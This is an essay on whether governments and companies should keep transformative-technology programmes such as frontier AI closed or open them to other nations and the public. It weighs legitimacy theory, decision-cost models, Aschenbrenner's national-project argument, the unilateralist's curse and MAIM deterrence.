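# Inclusive and exclusive governance of transformative technology: speed of preparation against legitimacy of decisions

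## What is traded off when a programme is kept small

A government or company that learns of a dangerous capability before others do has to decide whom to tell. Suppose an AI developer finds that its newest model can break into most of the software that hospitals, banks and power grids run on. The developer could tell no one and have its own staff work on defences, tell everyone, or take a middle course and tell only its government, or a few allied governments and the firms that maintain the software. Anthropic's restricted release of its model Claude Mythos in 2026 was a middle course of this kind. Each party the developer tells may bring skills and resources, but may also object, delay or leak. Meanwhile, other developers will probably reach the same capability on their own.

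The choice between exclusive and inclusive governance arises with any technology that could change the balance of power or put everyone at risk, from nuclear weapons to engineered viruses and frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). An exclusive programme confines knowledge and decisions to a small group, such as one company, one government or a few allies. An inclusive programme gives other affected nations, the public or both a part in the decisions. The first group's lead time runs from the day it knows of the capability to the day others possess it. It has to prepare within that time, through safety research, defences, rules and agreements. Small groups can usually decide sooner, but the people they didn't consult still bear the consequences and may refuse to go along with the decisions.

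### What a programme can share

A programme has at least four things to share or withhold: its knowledge, the work, the decisions and the benefits. It can share some of these without sharing the others. A government can employ thousands of people on a secret project but tell each of them only what their own task requires, a practice known as compartmentalisation. Scientists who publish a discovery share their knowledge without giving readers a say in their decisions.

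In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) shows how a project can share its profits widely without sharing control. He imagines a corporation that builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI system that matches people across nearly all intellectual work) and sells its shares around the world. All its shares carry a claim on the profits, but one class carries one vote per share, another ten and a third a thousand. Anyone could buy the first class, while the company might reserve the others for founders and for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Ordinary shareholders would then receive profits but have almost no say in decisions. Bostrom also describes data centres that keep running only while a minimum number of countries continue to send them signed cryptographic messages. Those countries would hold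 a joint veto without doing any of the technical work.

Unlike the other three, knowledge cannot be taken back once it is shared, and sharing it may spread the danger. It therefore matters that inclusion, as defined above, depends on who takes part in decisions. Other nations can vote on whether to deploy a weapon without having its blueprints. Conversely, a company that decides alone runs an exclusive programme even if it promises to give its profits to all humanity.

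Participation in a programme can range from one company to all states and the public. A single national government is the next step up from a company, but it is less inclusive than it sounds. Bostrom points out that the United States has about 4.2% of the world's people, so a purely American project would exclude the other 95.8% even if every American had an equal voice. Americans' voices may also be far from equal. During the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build the atomic bomb, even Vice President Truman was not told about the bomb until President Roosevelt died. The options beyond a single state, from less to more inclusive, are joint projects among allies, consortia such as the satellite organisation Intelsat, whose member countries had votes roughly in line with what they invested and used, and a body open to all states, perhaps under the United Nations.

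Public involvement can vary separately from the number of governments taking part. All governments could take part without consulting any citizens, and one government could consult its own citizens at length but no foreigners. Bostrom's shareholders are another kind of participant. He estimates a Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality from 0, perfect equality, to 1, where one person has everything) of about 0.96 for ownership and influence in an American national project, against perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for stock ownership worldwide, and concludes that open investment would be less unequal. This is a fair objection to equating government control with inclusion. But the comparison measures influence by money. People in poor countries would run the same risks as everyone else, yet Bostrom accepts that they would each have very little influence by this measure.

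### The right to decide

A group that decides for others needs some standing to do so. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Allen Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses of "legitimacy". An institution has normative legitimacy when it has the right to rule, which covers making rules and attaching penalties to breaking them. It has sociological, or perceived, legitimacy when people widely believe it has this right. Either can exist without the other. A committee might have every right to act but be widely distrusted because it works in secret, and a popular government might have its citizens' full confidence while exposing foreigners to a danger it has no right to impose.

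Perceived legitimacy matters to any programme that depends on other people's cooperation. People who accept an institution's authority have what Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane call a content-independent reason to comply, which holds whatever they think of a particular rule. A club member who has agreed to the club's rules, for example, follows even the pointless ones. Such support can survive a change in people's interests and does not depend on a credible threat.

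In *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf (2003) describes belief in a government's legitimacy as creating an obligation to comply with its policies, even when a policy harms a person's own interests and that person could easily escape the penalty. Without such beliefs, he argues, a liberal government would become either ineffective or a police state. He concludes that the need for legitimacy grows with the interests at stake. Policies that interfere with life, liberty or property need a great deal of justification, while policies that leave nobody much worse off need little. By this reasoning, a decision to build or release something that might kill millions of people would need more justification than almost any other.

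A decision needs legitimacy first among those who have to carry it out. Scharpf (2007), in *Reflections on multilevel legitimacy*, observes that national governments and courts apply almost all European law, so the Union is a "government of governments" and must be seen as legitimate chiefly by its member states. Much the same would hold for an international ban on a class of dangerous experiments. The states that host the laboratories would have to enforce it, and their citizens' opinions would count mostly through their governments.

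Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, uses Lincoln's phrase about government of, by and for the people to distinguish two reasons why people might owe a governing group obedience. Input legitimacy comes from participation ("by the people"), so people should comply because the decision expresses their own preferences. Output legitimacy comes from results ("for the people"), so they should comply because the decision serves their common interest and solves problems they could not solve separately. A closed group has almost no input legitimacy with outsiders and has to rely on results. This is awkward when the technology is dangerous, because outsiders cannot judge the results until after the group has taken the risk on their behalf. Scharpf also holds that in democratic states, strength in one kind of legitimacy never fully makes up for a deficit in the other.

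Participation also has a weakness. Scharpf says that consent is the best possible justification, because a person who agreed to something cannot complain of it afterwards, but that the search for consensus may prevent any effective solution where preferences conflict. Each additional veto guards against abuse but also lowers the capacity to act. Majority voting avoids vetoes only among people who already see themselves as one community and trust the majority to give some weight to the minority's welfare, and no such community spans the world.

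Democracy at home does not by itself make a government's decisions legitimate abroad. Scharpf gives the example of the German central bank, whose interest rates could cause unemployment in France, where nobody had authorised them. An elected government with a dangerous technology could likewise harm people in other countries who never authorised its decisions, and the harm could be worse than unemployment. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) adds a third source of legitimacy to Scharpf's two. This is "throughput", the efficiency, accountability, transparency and openness to consultation of the process between participation and results. A small programme that cannot offer outsiders a vote could still offer them some throughput legitimacy.

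Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane set out what an international institution, such as the World Trade Organization or the UN Security Council, would need in order to have the right to rule. They first reject three simpler tests. The consent of all states fails because many states tyrannise their own people and so have no legitimacy to confer, and because requiring it would give tyrannies a veto. The consent of democratic states is a better test, but it is insufficient because weak states often cannot refuse without serious harm, officials have much discretion that voters do not control, and people outside the democracies get no say. Global democracy fails because there is no global public or political structure to support it.

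In place of these tests, they propose the Complex Standard, which has three parts. First, democratic states should give the institution their continuing consent. Second, the institution should meet three substantive conditions. It should not persist in serious injustice, above all violations of the least controversial human rights. It should provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide significantly better. Its conduct should match its professed procedures and goals. Third, it should give outsiders the information they need to check all this and to contest its aims, including who is accountable to whom. The more of the substantive conditions an institution meets, and the more fully it meets them, the stronger its claim to legitimacy.

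An exclusive programme could partly defend itself under this standard. Allen Buchanan and Keohane allow that an institution may fail one or two of the substantive conditions and remain legitimate if the alternatives are grim enough and it has the means and the will to correct the fault. A group that alone can avert a catastrophe would argue that this exception applies to it. It would have more difficulty meeting the demand for information. In their view, an institution that persistently withholds what outsiders need to judge it is presumed illegitimate, just as a used-car buyer suspects a seller who will not let a mechanic inspect the car. The presumption is strong but rebuttable, and they grant that openness can wreck negotiations by tempting delegates to posture. The car comparison is somewhat weaker for a dangerous technology, because a programme may have an innocent reason to keep its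 methods secret. But that reason does not obviously justify concealing the programme's existence, its goals or the names of those in charge.

### The cost of agreement

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock (1962) put the trade-off between participation and speed into a simple form. They ask which voting rule a rational person would choose before knowing what the group will later vote on. Let N be the size of the group and n the number of members who must agree before it acts. Two costs depend on n.

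They call the first the external cost, C(n), meaning the harm a person expects from decisions that others take against that person's interests. It is highest when any single member can act for all. In their example, each resident of a town can order repairs to his own street at the expense of all taxpayers. The town spends far too much on roads because whoever orders a repair enjoys the whole benefit and pays a fraction of the bill. The external cost falls as n rises and reaches zero at unanimity, when every decision requires everyone's agreement. The corresponding cost for a closed programme is the exclusion cost, which is the harm that a decision does to people who had no part in it, including the resistance it provokes.

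The second is the decision cost, D(n), the time and effort of reaching agreement. It rises slowly while n is well below N, because a member who asks for too much is easy to replace. Near unanimity no replacement exists, so each member can withhold consent that all the others need and hold out for most of the gains. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock think that in a large group the decision cost, counting bargains that are never reached, might approach infinity.

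The best rule is the n that minimises C(n) + D(n). At that point, requiring one more person's agreement would add as much in decision cost as it removes in exclusion cost. Nothing in the argument favours a simple majority. Where a decision could strip people of basic rights, C(n) stays high until n is close to N, and a rational person may insist on near unanimity or prefer that the group not act at all. The argument's example is zoning law, under which changing the permitted use of one plot may need the agreement of nearly all the neighbours. Decisions about a technology that endangers everyone's life seem to belong in this class. But *The Rule of Unanimity*, the chapter that follows, also counts the failure to act jointly as a cost whenever joint action would have brought a benefit, and *The Costs of Decision-Making* treats the cost of reaching decisions as the only rational economic ground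 for accepting less than unanimity.

Two of the model's limits bear on who should join a programme. It compares voting rules within one fixed group, whereas a government with a secret is choosing the group. More seriously, it assumes that people pick the rule without knowing which side of later votes they will be on. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock say the analysis has little relevance where one coalition already has a clear advantage, because its members would never, on economic grounds, give the others an equal part. The first holder of a dangerous capability is in that position. They also note that a person who expects to be the dictator anticipates no external costs. Adding the two costs can therefore show what would be best for everyone, but the party making the choice will tend to ignore the external costs, except where resistance from others affects it.

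### Adding a deadline

In James Buchanan and Tullock's model, time is a cost like any other. With a dangerous capability it also runs out, because preparation is worth most before others have the capability. A small calculation shows how much this changes. The numbers are illustrative and rest on no data. Let

value = acceptance × (lead time − decision time),

with both times in months. Acceptance is the share of the preparation that outsiders go along with, from 0 to 1, and the value comes out in months of effective preparation. A closed group decides in 2 months with an acceptance of 0.3, a club of several states in 6 months with 0.6, and a universal body in 24 months with 0.9. A body that has not decided before the lead runs out scores zero.

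| Lead time | Closed group | Club | Universal body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 24 months | 6.6 | 10.8 | 0 |
| 72 months | 21.0 | 39.6 | 43.2 |

The closed group does best for leads between 2 and 10 months, the club between 10 and 60, and the universal body above 60. For any two groups with acceptances a₁ < a₂ and decision times t₁ < t₂, the more inclusive one does better once the lead exceeds (a₂t₂ − a₁t₁) / (a₂ − a₁). For the closed group and the club, this threshold is (3.6 − 0.6) / 0.3 = 10 months. It is sensitive to the guesses. If outsiders accepted half of what the closed group did instead of three tenths, the threshold would rise to 26 months.

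Multiplying by acceptance also assumes that all preparation needs outsiders to comply. That is true of a treaty but mostly not of repaired software or a vaccine stockpile. If acceptance were 1 for all three groups, the fastest would win at every lead time.

The formula also assumes that work starts only after everyone has agreed, but it can start earlier. Bostrom argues that companies open to foreign investors could continue AGI development immediately while an international framework developed around them. Suppose the closed group starts after 2 months and hands over to the club after 6 months, out of a total of 24. The result is 0.3 × 4 + 0.6 × 18 = 12, which is better than either group achieves alone. This holds only if the founders do hand over and the newcomers do not resent them for starting first.

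Lead time also depends on who is in the group. Bostrom expects rival powers to have stronger reasons to build their own AGI if the leader is an American national project or a privately held company than if it is a company they can invest in, although he concedes that the stakes now open to them are far too small to make them stop. With a lead of 9 months, the closed group scores 2.1 and the club 1.8. If exclusion spurs a rival to arrive 2 months sooner, the closed group's score drops to 1.5, below the club's. Leaks can reduce the club's lead instead. With a lead of 12 months, the club scores 3.6 and the closed group 3.0, but a leak that shortens the club's lead by 2 months lowers its score to 2.4. Bostrom doubts that a project with staff from nearly 200 countries could keep its secrets.

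Nobody knows the lead time in advance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists how to measure the American lead in AI among its open questions. If leads of 6, 24 and 72 months were equally likely, the closed group would average 9.6, the club 16.8 and the universal body 14.4. The club has the highest average, but it achieves nothing in one case out of three, and the universal body achieves nothing in two out of three. Someone who thinks that being completely unprepared would be fatal might reasonably choose the closed group despite its lower average.

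Finally, acceptance represents only perceived legitimacy. A group that successfully deceived the public would score well on it without gaining any more right to decide.

### The quantities in dispute

Barnett and Scher describe the same trade-off without numbers when they list the advantages and drawbacks of several courses for AI. An American national project could impose safeguards centrally, but it would bring an arms race and break international norms. An internationally agreed halt, which they favour, would have international legitimacy but be difficult to achieve. People who weigh these advantages and drawbacks differently are often making different guesses about the same few quantities.

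Those who would keep a programme small tend to expect a short lead, much quicker decisions inside the group than outside it, and heavy losses from leaks, and to think that the most valuable preparation is technical and needs no one else's permission. Those who would bring in other nations and the public expect outsiders to resist what a closed group decides, and rivals to speed up once shut out. They give full weight to the harm to excluded people, even those who cannot make trouble. A third camp would begin with a few partners and admit more by a rule or timetable fixed in advance. The most important estimates for this camp are how likely the founders are to keep to that commitment once they hold the advantage, and how far latecomers will still accept rules they had no part in writing.

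## The case for a small, closed programme

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the best-known cases for a closed AI programme in *The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects the United States government to take charge of developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in nearly all intellectual work) by 2027 or 2028. He mainly presents this as a forecast of what will happen whether or not anyone likes it, but he also considers it the only sane option.

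### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner bases his forecast on how governments react to emergencies. In late February 2020 hardly anyone in American public life took Covid seriously, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars. He expects AI to follow the same pattern. In his forecast, each new generation of models will convince more people to take AI seriously, until something frightening happens, such as an AI helping a novice to make a bioweapon or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the leading companies. The government will then move a core team of a few hundred researchers to a secure site, and the companies will more or less voluntarily merge their efforts. He doubts this will require outright nationalisation. The companies might work for the Defense Department under contract, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

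His first reason for preferring a government project is military. He thinks superintelligence could make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and that a lead of a few months might decide a war. No democracy lets a company's chief executive command nuclear weapons, and he sees no reason to treat superintelligence differently. He says courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the government's use of force for centuries, while the special governance arrangements of AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them.

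The second reason is the risk of theft. Training an AI model produces a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model without paying to develop it. Aschenbrenner believes that no company could protect its weights against the full effort of Chinese intelligence. Protection would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring of researchers, work in rooms built for classified material, limits on researchers' freedom to leave, and guarded data centres. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories already. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a RAND report which found that companies may be unable to stop theft by determined states without government help. However, a government could help guard a company's weights without taking over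 its decisions, so the need for security does not by itself justify a government project.

The third reason, safety, depends on the other two. Aschenbrenner wants the leader to be able to "spend some of our lead" on making its systems safe. If a rival has stolen the weights, the leader has no lead to use. If several American companies are competing, any company that pauses loses ground to the others, so they would all have to agree to pause together. A single project with secure weights could delay its next training run by three months if its safety tests gave ambiguous results.

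A project that is able to pause might not do so. In Aschenbrenner's own illustration, its leaders are considering such a delay when they receive intelligence that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. People recruited to win a race might well carry on. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether to centralise, therefore recommends that such a project set in advance the risk thresholds at which development must stop, and that its leaders remain willing to give up the race.

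Aschenbrenner wants the American programme to bring in Britain, Japan, South Korea and NATO members, in an alliance modelled on the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact under which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb. Other countries, including non-democracies, would give up their own superintelligence projects in return for peaceful benefits and a promise that the alliance would not use superintelligence offensively against them. He also suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials. The programme would still be exclusive, because most of the world would share in the benefits without taking part in the decisions.

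### What the US government has done

Five months after the essay appeared, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, took up the same historical model. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would give the executive branch authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The Secretary of Defense would give parts of the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill the rated orders before others. All 12 commissioners voted for the report, but they voted on its 32 recommendations together. The AGI recommendation includes no provision for pausing or for using a lead to work on safety, which is the part of Aschenbrenner's case that offers most to people outside the programme.

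The Trump administration then adopted some of the language and much of the urgency. A memo from the House Republican Policy Committee lists a January 2025 order that revoked or revised Biden-era requirements on AI developers, and a July action plan to speed up innovation and build infrastructure. The administration also announced Stargate, a $500 billion investment in AI infrastructure. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the country was "at the start of a new Manhattan Project", as Nolan (2025) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*.

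On 24 November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which he described as comparable to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), does not mention AGI and created something quite different from what the Commission wanted. It required the Energy Department to build a platform of supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI models, which researchers would use to work on at least 20 problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials. The department had 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of these problems.

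The Genesis Mission is also more open than the Manhattan Project was. Companies and universities can take part, the order provides for fellowships, and officials are to look for opportunities to work with scientists abroad. Outside collaborators must pass vetting and obey rules on classified material and exports. The Energy Secretary and the President's science adviser make the decisions, so collaborators share much of the work but have little control. The mission is evidence that the US government likes the comparison with the Manhattan Project, but only weak evidence that it has accepted the argument for a secret race to AGI.

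### Leaks, speed and vetoes

Much of the case for a closed programme would hold for any dangerous technology, and some of its arguments could hold even if others failed. One argument is that a secret is more likely to leak when more people know it. If each person with access had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking in a given year, independently of the others, a team of 300 would have a 26% chance of at least one leak that year, and a team of 3,000 would have a 95% chance. The one-in-a-thousand rate is invented. A small team may also be easier to vet, which would widen the gap.

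Two things weaken this argument in practice. A programme that has to build enormous data centres or uranium plants needs far more than 300 people. Compartmentalisation can keep only its central secrets within a small group, and Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite it. Outsiders may also work out the secret for themselves, which a smaller group of insiders would not prevent. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, recall that in the late 1970s probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was feeding the Cold War.

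A single chain of command also decides sooner. In James Buchanan and Tullock's terms, it keeps the decision cost low. Aschenbrenner expects the critical period to last about a year, with the situation changing every week and leaders making life-or-death choices on unclear data. A regulator that spends years on evaluations and standards would be too slow, and a council of governments presumably would be too.

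Yet Aschenbrenner's own account of the atomic bomb shows that a hierarchy can also be slow. After Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in 1939, the government set up a committee that did little, and the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for only $6,000 in research funding. The British concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored their report for months, and the full effort began only in December. Leo Szilard, the physicist who had drafted Einstein's letter, thought that officials had delayed the project by at least a year. A single chain of command can act quickly once the people at the top are convinced, but it may hold everyone else up until then.

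A small membership also leaves fewer people who can block a decision. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock worried about members who hold out for a better bargain, but Bostrom and colleagues show that well-meaning members can also block good proposals. If every member must consent and each sincerely but mistakenly rejects a good proposal one time in ten, five members will pass it 59% of the time and 50 members about 0.5% of the time. They cite vetoes by the five permanent members of the UN Security Council as an example, while granting that many of these reflect national interests rather than honest error. But this is an argument against requiring unanimity, and a large body that decides by majority avoids the problem if the outvoted members comply.

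### Fewer holders of a dangerous capability

Closing a programme can also limit how many actors are able to do harm. Bostrom and colleagues consider cases where several actors all want what is best for everyone, and any one of them can take a step that affects the rest. In one of their examples, any of 20 countries could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that it would be a mistake, but the twentieth judges that it would do more good than harm and goes ahead, and the temperature falls for all 20. Because the most optimistic actor in effect decides for the rest, there is a tendency towards too much action, which Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse.

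If each of n independent actors has probability p of acting rashly, the probability that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.02, the result is about 10% for 5 actors and 64% for 50. The difference comes only from the number of actors, since each is equally careful in both groups.

Bostrom and colleagues derive p, the chance that a single actor wrongly goes ahead, from errors of judgement. Let V be the true value of the step, negative if it is harmful. Each actor estimates V with a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. When V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a single actor wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one does so is about half. The curse is worst for moderately harmful steps, because actors rarely mistake a very harmful step for a good one.

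The formula assumes that the errors are independent. Actors who read the same research and use the same tests will tend to make the same mistakes, and if they always erred together, 50 of them would be no more dangerous than one. If half of each actor's 2% risk came from a mistake that all of them would make at once, the chance of a rash act among 50 would be about 40% instead of 64%. Rivalry, however, raises the risk, since an actor who fears that another will move first may take risks it would otherwise avoid, making p rise with n.

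A small group can also make mistakes on its own. An actor with a 2% chance of making a rash choice each time has the same 64% chance of making at least one in 50 independent choices, and there may be nobody outside the group who can correct it. Bostrom and colleagues consider a rule under which only the tallest person able to act may decide. This removes the unilateralist's curse but gives no protection if that person is biased or mistaken. A majority vote among those able to act does much better because it discards the extreme opinions.

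In Bostrom and colleagues' model, with V at −1, one actor deciding alone errs about 16% of the time, and five actors who are each free to go ahead produce a harmful step about 58% of the time. If the five accept a majority vote, the figure falls to about 3%. The curse is therefore a reason to limit how many actors can use a dangerous capability on their own authority, but not how many take part in deciding, since under these assumptions more voters make the decision safer. Bostrom and colleagues also raise the possibility of giving a vote to everyone the step would affect. That programme would be inclusive while keeping the capability in few hands, but it would work only if the holders obeyed the vote.

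The historical evidence for the argument is mixed. In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, imported one or two dozen wild rabbits for sport, and their descendants devastated large areas of farmland. But Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have stopped them. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most officials with the same access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an internet forum, builds on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest, however, that the successes may be more memorable than the failures. The record is also an uncertain guide to the technologies at issue here, because nobody would have been left to record a unilateral act that destroyed civilisation.

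### Sabotage by rivals

All these arguments assume that outsiders will let the programme run. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that they will not. A state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence has to consider that the rival could lose control of its system and endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate everyone else. Both outcomes threaten the watching state's survival, so it has every reason to stop the project before completion. A closed programme meant to secure a permanent advantage would therefore provoke an attack.

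They propose a deterrence regime based on this fact and call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as physical strikes on data centres. Knowing this, no state makes the bid. They think the great powers are already in roughly this position, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. They also want states to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and to go on competing in ordinary economic and military uses. Hendrycks added in an interview with Lawfare that racing ahead is not a robust plan because neither side can assume it will have a substantial lead.

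In the earlier calculation, sabotage shortens the lead. If an attack cut the closed group's lead from 9 months to 3, its score would fall from 2.1 to 0.3. But a club of allies that left out the strongest rival might provoke the same attack. This objection therefore depends more on whether the programme excludes a state able to wreck it than on how many members it has.

Aschenbrenner expects attempts at sabotage and wants to defend the data centres against them. He also wants to offer excluded countries benefits and a promise of restraint, but a rival would have to trust that promise from a state that was about to become far stronger than itself. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes deterrence as promising but limited. It argues that if defences made projects very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, and deterrence based on missile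 strikes alone would be dangerously unstable.

That paper also argues that deterrence probably could not hold AI back permanently. It might delay the most advanced systems, but it would not end progress, and even a limited attack could escalate into a wider war. Defenders of MAIM can reply that delay is still better than racing, because mutual deterrence slows both sides and gives everyone more time to prepare. That reply is reasonable as long as each side can tell which projects cross the line, because a mistake could start the war that the regime is meant to prevent.

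### Whether secrecy would help

The objection that a rival would sabotage the programme would not apply if the programme stayed secret. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible that a programme could be hidden from a superpower, because satellites can spot large data centres and spies can find out what goes on inside them. Aschenbrenner's version could not stay secret, because Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for it and the leading companies would merge publicly. He also believes that foreign intelligence services can already get into those companies, so by his own account a rival would be likely to find out about the project.

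Other programmes would be easier to conceal. A company that found a much more efficient way to train AI could use it in its existing data centres, and satellite images would show no change. A laboratory that engineers viruses can fit in a single building. The sabotage objection is weaker in these cases, though spies remain a danger. A state that suspects a hidden project but cannot inspect it may also assume the worst and strike.

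Hendrycks and colleagues object to a bid for dominance. A rival has little reason to attack a small team that is only repairing software or stockpiling vaccines, but secrecy makes it hard for the team to prove that this is all it is doing.

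## The case for involving other nations and the public

Advocates of inclusion argue that people have a right to take part in decisions that could kill them or transform their lives, and that decisions turn out better when outsiders take part. These arguments lead to different conclusions when a closed group would do the better job. If people have a right to take part, a secret programme wrongs them even when it succeeds. If participation is only a means to better results, a programme may leave people out whenever including them would make the results worse.

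### The right to take part

Most arguments for the right start from the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whom a decision affects should have a say in it. *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren 2017) traces its appeal to an intuition about what democracy is for, which is that people without a say are at the mercy of forces they can barely control. The philosopher Robert Goodin gave the principle its widest form in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). *Democratically Binding* (Goodin 2011) restates that form as the view that the voters should include everyone whom any possible decision, on any possible agenda, would probably affect.

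He words it this broadly to keep the principle coherent. Who a decision affects depends on its outcome, so a rule that gave votes only to those affected could not identify the voters until the vote was over. A rule limited to the items on the agenda would also fail, because a company could avoid consulting anyone about a dangerous model by keeping its risks off the agenda.

Goodin concludes from this wording that the electorate should be worldwide and everyone should be able to vote on everything, because almost any decision has some possible outcome that would affect almost anyone alive. He argues that including the few people with nothing at stake does no harm, because they would vote at random and leave the result unchanged. He concedes that sovereign states and language barriers may make such an electorate impossible, and that it may be morally undesirable while people have so little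 sympathy for strangers.

Few people would want a worldwide vote on one country's bus timetables, and critics have also attacked the premise that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* argues that the case for global democracy never makes clear what is wrong with being affected. A baker who cuts prices affects the baker next door but doesn't owe him a vote. This is a good objection to voting on everything, but it has much less force against a say in whether to build something that might kill everyone, because the wrong in that case is plain.

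A narrower rule, the all-subjected principle, gives a say only to people whom a state coerces. In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (2025), Sterre van Buuren argues that both principles give all of humanity a say over nuclear weapons, because deterrence threatens whole populations with violence and the famines after a nuclear war would cross every border. Yet only some citizens of nine states have any control over these weapons. Citizens of allied countries under an American "nuclear umbrella" help pay for it and become targets, but they don't control it either. The narrower rule applies less easily to a company training an AI model, because the company endangers people without threatening them.

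Future people pose a further difficulty, since they can't vote on decisions that may determine whether they exist. Goodin suggests that guardians could represent them, as parents represent young children. This idea would not support a closed programme that claimed to be a guardian for everyone, because guardians act for people who cannot speak for themselves, and most of the people a secret programme endangers are living adults.

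The most common objection is that the all-affected principle would make decisions impossible. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* replies that the principle identifies who has a claim to inclusion and does not prescribe a form of government. People could exercise that claim through delegates, or by voting only on a few large questions, such as whether to build a technology at all. They would not each need a veto, which raises decision costs in James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's model. The objection therefore applies to consulting the world each week about a training run, but not to consulting it beforehand about goals and limits. No existing institution could hold such a vote and make the losers accept the result, so the claim may amount to as much participation as time and the available institutions allow.

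### What experts cannot settle

A defender of closed programmes can accept that everyone's interests count and still say that experts would protect those interests better. The political scientist Robert Dahl calls this view guardianship, meaning rule by a minority with the knowledge to identify the public good and the virtue to pursue it. He argued against it in his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship*. In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture drawn from the book, Dahl (1985) says that the case for guardianship is strongest in nuclear policy, because few subjects are as complex and none could affect more people so badly.

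Dahl answers by distinguishing instrumental knowledge, which concerns how the world works, from moral knowledge. Nuclear planners have plenty of instrumental knowledge. But they also have to decide whether a government may risk a nuclear war to prevent one, which targets it may hit, and when surrender would be better than fighting on. Their training does not equip them to answer such questions better than other people, and Dahl suspects it may dull their moral sense.

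Dahl asks readers to choose between two strategies. Strategy A has a substantial chance of preventing nuclear war indefinitely, but a war would kill virtually all Americans. Strategy B is much less likely to prevent war, but a war would kill about a quarter of them. Dahl gives no probabilities, so suppose the chance of war is 10% under A and 40% under B. Expected deaths are then about 10% of the population under either strategy (0.10 × 100% and 0.40 × 25%). Someone who wants above all to avoid a war will choose A, and someone who wants above all for the country to survive will choose B. An expert might correct the probabilities, but has no special authority to say which choice is right.

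Experts also reason badly about risk. Dahl cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people chose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most people chose the certain 200, but most switched when the experimenters reworded the same options. Sophisticated respondents switched as often as naive ones. The experiment undermines the claim that experts are wiser, but it gives no reason to think the public would do better.

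Dahl's argument applies only to a group whose authority the public can never take back, so it does not rule out voters delegating technical decisions to experts they can dismiss. His claim that democracies learn from their mistakes is a strong argument about taxes or schools but a weak one about an engineered pandemic or a superintelligence that escapes control, because a single mistake might leave nobody to learn from it.

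### Consent to war

The literary scholar Elaine Scarry argues in her book *Thermonuclear Monarchy* that nuclear weapons took away a form of consent that Americans used to have. According to Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014), she reasons that the US Constitution put two checks on war, because Congress had to declare it and a large part of the population had to agree to fight. She calls nuclear weapons "out of ratio" because they let a handful of people kill millions without the help of soldiers who might refuse.

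Scarry says that "soldiers ratify a war." She attributes the South's defeat in the American Civil War largely to the desertion of 250,000 soldiers. After the First World War, Churchill wanted to send troops against the Bolsheviks but told Lloyd George that the soldiers wouldn't let him. Secrecy has weakened consent further. Scarry counts nine occasions on which presidents considered using nuclear weapons or came close to nuclear war, and says the public didn't learn of eight of them for 30 or 40 years.

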